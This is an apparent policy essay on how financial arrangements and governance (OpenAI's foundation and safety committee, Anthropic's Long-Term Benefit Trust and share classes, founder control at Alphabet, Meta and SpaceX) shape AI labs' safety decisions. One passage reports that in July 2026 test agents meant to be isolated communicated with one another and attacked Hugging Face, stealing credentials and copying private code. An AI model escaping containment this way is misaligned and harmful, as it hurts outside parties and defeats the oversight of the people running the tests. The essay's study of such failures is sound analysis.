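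Kokotajlo had a financial reason to stay silent. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares. The threat alone could still have kept people quiet. This threat is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's financial arrangements weakened what the NRC calls an environment for raising concerns. However, the money at stake belonged to employees, and no outside investor is known to have asked for the terms.

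In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months in the past. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and one tester said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain part of the reduction, but it is less likely to replace the slow exploration that finds dangers nobody thought to test for.

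The timing offers little evidence that new investment caused each change. OpenAI made its most generous safety promise soon after its largest investment up to then, and it ended the superalignment team five months before the first funding round that depended on restructuring. The report about shorter testing came within two weeks of SoftBank's deal, but it described a trend that had begun earlier, and the people interviewed mainly blamed competition. Because OpenAI always needed another funding round, investors could have influenced managers throughout this period in ways the timing would not reveal.

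The closest thing to direct evidence of an investor bypassing safety work comes from the Musk trial. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* adds that Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but wanted "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Because Microsoft was a distributor as well as an investor, it could release the model to users itself without having to persuade OpenAI's directors.

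OpenAI has also added safeguards. In May 2024, the board created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. In September, Altman left the committee and Kolter took charge. Kolter testified in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that other teams had taken over some of the research from the two teams it dissolved. Without comparable counts for earlier years, this figure can't show whether safety staff have become a larger or smaller share of the company.

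### Who can stop a release now

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe enough to release, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman, or someone designated in his place, still makes the first decision, after which the Safety and Security Committee can intervene.

The authority of the foundation's committee comes partly from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security matters. On those matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing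 Delaware requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation. A board deciding whether to accept the hypothetical $5 billion delay would have to weigh the harm to outsiders without considering the loss to shareholders.

The rule's scope is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security. The foundation controls the board through a special class of stock, which the foundation's own directors can give up. They would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change that removed the foundation's sole right to appoint board members. The memorandum does not give the attorney general an explicit veto, though general charity law would allow a legal challenge.

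Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be overseeing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The nine must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. Kolter chairs the committee, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the company's directors regularly get. Christiano, who led safety research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the foundation and the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. OpenAI had promised to have a second director serving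 only on the foundation's board, and Christiano was appointed a few weeks before the deadline.

The foundation was meant to be free of investors' interests, but it has become one of the largest investors in the company it controls. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, according to KPBS (2025). After OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that the stake might have fallen to about 22%, worth $190 billion. If halting a release lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose $19 billion. By comparison, it planned to spend at least $1 billion on its charitable work in the following year. It will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Committee members are allowed to consider only the mission, but they could tell themselves that money for curing diseases serves it.

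The committee is not publicly known to have blocked a model permanently. Kolter testified that it had "formally requested a delay" twice, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that managers had not resisted. Although he had some reason to present the committee's work favourably, this is good evidence that it does more than approve whatever it receives. Its strength is harder to judge because he did not say publicly which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. Those details matter because managers may accept a delay of a few days but fight one that would let a rival take the lead.

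A serious incident in July 2026 exposed a different weakness. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

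One employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while", which resembles how NASA's engineers came to accept falling foam. There is no sign that investors influenced the decision to continue. The committee's power over releases could not have prevented the accident, which happened during testing. The committee can also demand safeguards during development, but only if someone tells it about the danger, and it is not publicly known whether anyone did before the attack.

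Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Yet the agreement with California requires the company to supply the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and lets the foundation's board decide if the two disagree. The foundation could therefore insist on a team to check what managers report.

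OpenAI gave the committee oversight of its investigation into the attack. In August, it paused a significant part of the training and testing of its next model, Astra, until the work met stricter security requirements, and promised to update the Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and by 10 September it was offering banks a version of ChatGPT that used Astra. The pause shows that OpenAI's managers would accept some delay for safety while preparing to sell shares to the public, although it was short and followed an embarrassing failure.

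### The postponed listing

OpenAI, then valued at about $852 billion, filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. It said it might wait to go public because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) also reported that employees would be able to sell shares at that valuation. This reduced one source of pressure for a quick listing, since staff no longer needed an IPO to cash out their shares.

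In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not feel pressure to go public and had a lot to do on safety and alignment, including work with governments and the rest of the industry. His explanation is believable because the Hugging Face attack had happened less than two months earlier.

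Other explanations had come earlier, however. Stan (2026) points out in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that a 2027 listing had been expected for months. In June, Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a $1 trillion valuation. OpenAI had also spoken of waiting until the business was ready. A listing would have required it to publish detailed accounts while investors doubted that its revenue could justify its spending, and it could afford to wait because it had raised $122 billion in March.

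Safety concerns may have strengthened a decision OpenAI was already inclined to make for financial reasons. If investors offer the $1 trillion valuation while important safety work is unfinished, Altman's next decision will be better evidence of how much safety matters.

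## Anthropic: a trust-elected board majority and a stock-market listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026, two months after Altman ruled out an OpenAI listing that year. Its founders decided who would vote on what before selling any shares, and public investors, who supplied more than $80 billion, got almost no say in who runs the company.

The founders had decided years earlier that being a public benefit corporation was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors consider other people's interests but does not make them accountable to those people. Anthropic therefore created a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company and gave it a growing power to elect directors.

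### Who votes on what

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes five classes of stock. Two of them, F and T, consist of a single share each.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
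| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

General votes decide shareholder proposals and elect the other three directors. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that selling more stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote, and that founders can give away 98% of their own stock and still have a say in how that joint share is voted. The bidder in Hart and Zingales's example could buy every Class A share and still lose the vote. Two people cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said the founders' extra votes were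 partly meant to insulate them from shareholder pressure.

Public shareholders could gain influence if the founders disagreed. When most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal backed by 60% of Class A votes would pass with 60% overall. The founders lose their share once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which companies have used to deter hostile takeovers.

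Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic differs because its founders can't elect most of the board either.

The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It can fill only three of those seats on its own, because the fourth needs additional approval. The directors it elected held a majority only from April, when Vas Narasimhan joined, until Jay Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, which left the board split evenly between directors elected by the trust and directors elected by shareholders. Under the charter in force at that time, loops found, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

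### The trustees

The trust has places for five trustees, and four were in office at the time of the listing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on national security

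Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Zinner notes that they must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. KSL explains that she can do so because Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from the usual requirement that the committee be independent. The trust's power over the board gives Anthropic this status, so a safeguard against management is also the source of the exemption.

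Nothing suggests that the committee can veto a new trustee. But Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, who then began choosing their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

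In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). There is no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. Still, although trustees own no Anthropic stock, those who think they might later work for the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

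None of the four trustees is known for research on AI safety. Stubbs can probably follow a technical argument better than most outsiders, and Fontaine knows about national security, but neither has worked on controlling AI systems. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI labs closely, describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' lack of expertise matters less if the trust picks directors who understand AI safety, but so far it has mostly picked people who have run large companies.

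### Changing the trust and enforcing it

Shareholders have always had some way to override the trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's original design as outside counsel, describe that design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Most amendments would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without their agreement. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, and planned to raise the required majority as the trust gained power.

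The listing changed who could use such a majority. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' Class E stock as carrying a vote on specified protections, which suggests that the founders cannot remove those protections on their own. Suppliers without votes cannot remove them either, and public shareholders would need the founders' support.

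The structure protects the trustees much better against investors than against the people who work at Anthropic. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors lost to a chief executive backed by his staff and Microsoft. The same coalition at Anthropic could lawfully overrule the trust without threatening mass resignation. Employees might vote to defend the trust if the founders became reckless, but many employees own stock and would lose money if the trust halted a valuable release.

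Outsiders have an even harder time enforcing the trust's rules. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, a shareholder or group can sue only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and it must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The calculation leaves out the founders' special share and any stock the trustees own.

Few investors could meet that condition. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of the company in non-voting stock. If the 10% is measured against the remaining two-thirds and the company is worth about $1.5 trillion, the stake would cost about $100 billion. An investor who bought it at the listing could not sue until November 2027. By contrast, a shareholder needs only $2 million of stock to sue the directors over their duty to balance interests.

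The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the trust without meeting this test, which helps if one of them breaks the rules and another objects. If all three agreed to ignore a rule, almost nobody else could take them to court. The public, whom the trust exists to protect, has no right to sue.

### A safety team asks for a delay

Suppose Anthropic's safety team finds a worrying result three weeks before a launch and asks for two more months of testing. Customers are expecting the model, and the quarter's revenue depends on it.

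Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it makes development and release decisions case by case, and warns investors that it may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it. Managers are therefore clearly allowed to delay a release, but Sharma, who sits on international committees on AI standards, looked for someone who could force them to.

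Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, leaves most of the decision to launch a model with management. The company prepares a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The safety team can advise them, but the launch can normally go ahead if both are satisfied. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with an Anthropic report that the risk from misaligned models was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

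Managers need explicit approval of the Risk Report from both the board and the trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds relatively little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. This is the trust's most direct power over a model.

A manager at Anthropic who argued against delaying a release because a rival would release anyway would need the agreement of people with no stake in the company's revenue. That argument is the most tempting one in a race. In the earlier example, a rival's release restored 60% of the risk that a delay had removed, which made waiting look much less worthwhile.

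But the special approval applies only if someone decides that the argument "relies heavily" on what rivals are doing. Managers could instead argue, perhaps sincerely, that their safeguards are good enough, and then they would not need it. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how managers, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement. Neither the prospectus nor the policy is clear on this. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule that managers must defer to the board on releases.

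The board could still step in, because it can dismiss the chief executive. In October, its safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust elected. The committee helps oversee the safety and security of models but, unlike OpenAI's, has no publicly known power to halt a release.

Even if the committee persuaded the third trust-elected director, Reed Hastings, the October board could still split three to three, and under the old charter the chief executive would break the tie. The trustees would then have to fill the empty seat with someone who supported the delay, because they cannot remove shareholder-elected directors. That might take longer than the two months at issue, so the trust is better placed to change who runs Anthropic over several years than to stop a model at short notice.

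Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment presents the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. According to Popular AI, however, the company's prospectus states that the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

### The cost of waiting

Anthropic can better afford to wait than most companies. It raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a $965 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Mowshowitz found that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

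The listing then roughly doubled Anthropic's cash. Zinner counts about $81 billion from the public, $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, and enough from extra shares to bring the total to nearly $120 billion. After fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold stock, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion.

Anthropic's spending commitments are even larger, at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026.

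Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months. If a delay meant missing a whole quarter of growth at that rate, the company would, by a rough calculation, lose about $7.6 billion in revenue, or 3% of the $248 billion in cash it had after the listing. That cash would also cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over. Anthropic therefore does not face the shortage of cash that Cohn and Wardlaw linked to injuries.

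At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's $900 billion in long-term commitments equals more than 13 years of revenue, so the company can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly or raises more money. One delay would not threaten that, but a policy of always waiting until the safety team was satisfied might, particularly if customers moved to a rival and stayed. The commitments also make it harder to slow down later, because the company must pay for most of the computing power whether or not it has a model to sell.

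A delay would also affect managers and staff through the share price. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $2.1 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, so a founder who kept that promise would personally lose about $0.4 billion. The pledge weakens a founder's personal reason to rush, but $0.4 billion is still a lot of money, and some founders may care just as much about how much they can give to charity.

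### What suppliers can do

Most of the seven companies that bought stock in the private sale were already Anthropic's suppliers. Zinner reports that Anthropic gets chips or computing capacity, sometimes through intermediaries, from Microsoft, Google, Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia. The other two buyers, Micron and TSMC Partners, belong to the wider chip industry. After the sale, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic, and Amazon, which had invested earlier, owned 14.6%. None of this stock carries general voting rights, though it usually becomes voting Class A stock if sold to an unrelated buyer.

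Anthropic's suppliers have contracts with the company as well as shares in it. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as the two companies delivered and deployed an agreed number of AMD's chips. Google had promised another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, offered Anthropic loans to help pay the rent on that equipment and then bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

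Terms like these could affect safety without mentioning it. If a lab gets money when it uses more chips, a pause in training might delay the payment. A lender that is also a supplier and a shareholder has three reasons to want the lab to use more computing power. Google has mixed interests because it profits from Anthropic's success but also competes with the company.

The listing reduced some of this influence. At closing, Google paid $10 billion and AMD paid $2.5 billion of the money they had already promised, and Anthropic did not have to meet the original conditions to receive it. Another $12.5 billion under the two agreements is still conditional, equal to about 5% of the company's cash.

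Zinner points out that the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. No public evidence shows a supplier using them to influence a safety decision in either direction. Such pressure could stay private, though, since Microsoft's objections to possible OpenAI directors became public only because of a lawsuit. Suppliers may also have more influence through the scarcity of their chips than through any financing clause.

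### The promise to pause

In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors pressed ahead.

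That argument is serious, because if a careful lab stops and careless ones continue, the careful lab loses customers, researchers and any influence over the industry, and the world may be no safer. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the lab, and competition is the main reason it would. Anthropic withdrew the promise because of roughly the same competitive pressure that had made people want one.

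The evidence that shareholders caused the change is weak. Anthropic was still a private company, and it cited competition as its reason. Managers may have been thinking about investors, since the company raised the $65 billion only three months later, but nobody has shown that any investor asked for the change.

The policy then in force required board approval for changes, after consultation with the trust, so the trustees had a formal opportunity to object. If they objected to this change, they have not done so publicly.

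Mowshowitz thought the prospectus went further in the same direction. He read it as saying that Anthropic would allow outside evaluators inside the company but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, prospective investors had already influenced what Anthropic said, whether or not they influenced what it did. But the prospectus still warns of catastrophe, and companies have legal reasons to write these documents cautiously.

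On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November, they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

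The prospectus gives the complaint some support. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The list of signatures is weaker evidence because the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, probably had very different ideas of what a safe company would do. The statement also judged Anthropic against a standard of safety, not against other labs. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and it could be both.

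### The delay of 30 November

Less than two weeks after the listing, Anthropic chose on its own to delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would not release new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait addresses the charge that Anthropic was racing towards AI that improves itself, although two weeks is short.

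Critics can fairly object that the training delay will barely slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, which presumably helps explain the small effect, and other labs have not stopped.

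However, the estimate covers only one of the relevant questions. The delay could reduce risk even if no other dates change, if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal or to fix faults in how it trains them. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will, because they do not know what security and alignment work Anthropic planned to finish by January, or whether it would wait longer if that work were late.

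The pause in general releases is probably the more expensive decision, because new models bring in customers. But investors have more reason to support it, because people can often trace misuse by customers to a particular company, and that misuse can lead to lawsuits or new regulation. The training delay is more unusual because its benefits are harder for investors to see, and in Stein's model, managers neglect work of that kind.

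These decisions are evidence against the simplest prediction about listed companies, that a lab will stop accepting delays once it has public shareholders. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic's structure works. Amodei announced them himself, and nobody has reported that the board or the trust required them. A chief executive with no trust above him could have done the same if he had enough cash and the shareholders could not outvote the founders. The November statement, published 12 days earlier, may also have played a part, though such a delay could easily have taken longer than that to plan.

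The best test of the trust would be a case in which it wanted a delay and Amodei did not.

### Whether the trust is a real check

There seems to be no public record of Anthropic's trust overruling management, removing a director or refusing to approve a Risk Report. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, is known to have asked for two delays.

The lack of visible conflict has several possible explanations, which are hard to tell apart from outside. The trustees may agree with managers who already take safety seriously. They may have changed decisions through private advice, which Kahn describes as part of their role. They may also lack the expertise, time or willingness to object.

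People who have studied the structure disagree about how much power the trust has. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust has enormous influence and can block important decisions. Investors' advocates worry about this power. Frazier thinks the arrangement is one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen, but doubts whether its documents settle who has the final say over a dangerous model. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over only after that.

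People disagree partly because they are looking at different decisions. The trust has a lot of influence over who sits on the board. According to loops, the company must also notify the trust before certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, which would give its directors time to respond. The trust has much less influence over an ordinary release, unless managers rely on the argument about rivals' models.

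The trust is also more independent of investors than of the founders. Investors cannot appoint or remove trustees, and nearly all of them lack enough votes to take the trust to court. The founders helped to choose the first trustees, control the general vote and, with the employees' support, can overrule the trust. The trust is therefore a strong defence against shareholders pushing a careful management to hurry, but a considerably weaker one against the founders taking too much risk, perhaps because they believe that a worse company would otherwise win.

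The trustees have a regular opportunity to disagree in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company intends to publish a report like this every year, which is more often than Delaware law requires. The commentary would be more useful if it listed each Risk Report that the trust had to approve and any advice that managers had rejected.

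The trustees could also increase their power by filling the fourth seat and keeping it filled. They could appoint someone who has worked on AI safety and has no management job at Anthropic, a kind of director the board has lacked. With the seat filled, the chief executive would have no tie to break.

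## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: a parent company or a controlling founder

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI group and xAI all belong to listed companies in which one or two founders hold most of the votes. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders to force a release or cut a safety budget. If pressure from outside shareholders were the main threat to safety, these labs should be unusually careful.

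The founders get most of their votes from special shares that carry ten votes each. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) gives the figures for Alphabet, which owns Google, and for Meta. The figures for SpaceX, which owns xAI, come from its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and from Fortune (2026).

| Lab | Listed company | Controlling founders | Votes | Share of the stock's value |
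|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.9% | Under 20% |
| Meta's AI group | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | Under 20% |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.4% | About 42% |

A founder who controls a company's votes but owns only part of its stock bears only part of the cost of caution. The delay in the earlier example cost shareholders $4 billion and spared other people $9 billion, so a sole owner would accept it only if they valued each dollar of other people's losses at 44 cents or more. A founder with 42% of the stock would bear $1.68 billion of the loss, and the other shareholders would bear the rest, so 19 cents would be enough. For a founder with 20% of the stock, 9 cents would be enough.

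A founder who wants to be first, or who dislikes restrictions on principle, can also act recklessly, because other people would bear most of any resulting harm.

### Google DeepMind: promises from a parent company

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Google promised DeepMind's founders that an ethics board would oversee their technology and that it would not be put to military use. Neither company would say who sat on the ethics board. In February 2025, Google dropped the pledge in its published AI principles not to develop AI for weapons.

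DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups (Singh, 2021). Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. Fudzilla (2021) reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told staff that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review their work.

DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion it had lent the lab. By the time the talks ended, Sundar Pichai had also taken over Alphabet from Page, who ran Google when it bought DeepMind. Page and Brin's votes protected Alphabet from its other shareholders, but they gave DeepMind no independence from its parent.

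In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. He lost the hope of independence but gained authority over far more of Google's AI work, which he could choose to use to improve safety. The merged lab also builds Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products, so a delay now hurts Google's business more.

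Google had been slower than OpenAI to release a chatbot, partly because it feared for its reputation. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up its ethics reviews. Page and Brin, who had stepped back from daily management, joined meetings about how to respond to ChatGPT. Two years later, Brin, a controlling founder, cited the race with other labs when he asked Gemini staff for more speed and fewer restrictions. He told them that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity and complained that Google was building "nanny products".

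Hassabis or Pichai can delay a model, and Alphabet's board could order them to. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities, councils within Google and the lab review the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. Google has not named anyone outside the company who can stop a release.

The lab's best-documented lapse concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a summary of its abilities and safety tests, until 22 days later. Tulsee Doshi, who led Gemini's product team, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and had already tested the model's safety. At the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash also had no model card, although it was no longer experimental.

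That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise, made at an AI summit in Seoul, to be open about its safety testing. Google replied that it had kept its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. According to Time, the institute got access only after the release. Because Google's report came late, outsiders could not challenge the results before the public began using the model, though the delay does not prove that Google skipped its own tests.

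### Meta: a founder who can ignore the share price

Zuckerberg has long been able to defeat any challenge to his control. When shareholders voted in 2015 on a proposal to give every share one vote, he personally held 55% of the voting power, according to Fortune (2015), and the proposal failed.

Zuckerberg's AI spending shows how much freedom his control of Meta gives him. Meta's shares fell 11% in a day in October 2025 after the company raised its spending plans. Three months later, it forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, up from about $72 billion in 2025. Zuckerberg could also disregard investors to pay for a long delay, but here he did so to build faster.

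Zuckerberg also reorganised Meta's AI work with little need for anyone else's consent. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, its long-established research laboratory.

Meta's release policy has followed Zuckerberg's views too. For years, the company let people download its Llama models, which it could not take back if someone found a dangerous use for them. In July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that this openness made AI safer. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta had already committed, in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, to withhold models it judged too dangerous. Safety may explain the change, but Meta had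 also just spent billions on researchers, which gave it a commercial reason to stop giving their work away.

The clearest evidence of neglect concerns Meta's chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had earlier scolded managers for being too cautious about launching chatbot companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that account. If it is accurate, Zuckerberg, whom shareholders could not remove, was himself pressing staff to be less cautious.

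### How shareholders voted on AI

Barchart reports that at Meta's 2026 annual meeting, Zuckerberg described four opportunities in AI, including personal agents and AI hardware. Shareholders rejected every proposal from other investors. Zuckerberg's votes decided some of those results but not the ones on AI.

*Meta AGM Results*, a post by the governance blogger Mr. CorpGov, recalculates the Meta results by subtracting Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes from the votes against each proposal. The subtraction is reasonable, because any proposal he supported would have passed. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, published the totals for Alphabet. The last column for Alphabet is a rough calculation that assumes that Page and Brin voted against each proposal and that all other shareholders voted. With lower turnout, support among the other shareholders would have been higher.

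| Proposal in 2026 | Support, all votes | Support without the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Meta: assess the risks of how it uses data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta: child safety and executives' pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.2% | At least 66% |
| Alphabet: assess the risks of how it uses data for AI | 12.3% | At least 26% |
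| Alphabet: make the audit committee oversee AI | 3.7% | At least 8% |

Judging by the Meta figures, Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes on these proposals, so any of them would have failed with 31% even if every other voter had supported it. His votes also helped elect the board. One director, John Elkann, won 82.7% of all votes but only 44.6% of those cast by other shareholders.

Founder control therefore stopped the other shareholders from gaining equal votes. The proposals for more oversight of AI would have failed even without founder control, because most of the other shareholders voted against them. Amazon, where no founder holds a majority, had similar results. Its most popular AI proposal, on whether data centres would prevent it from meeting its climate targets, won 18.4%. Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026, although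 the mix of proposals changed.

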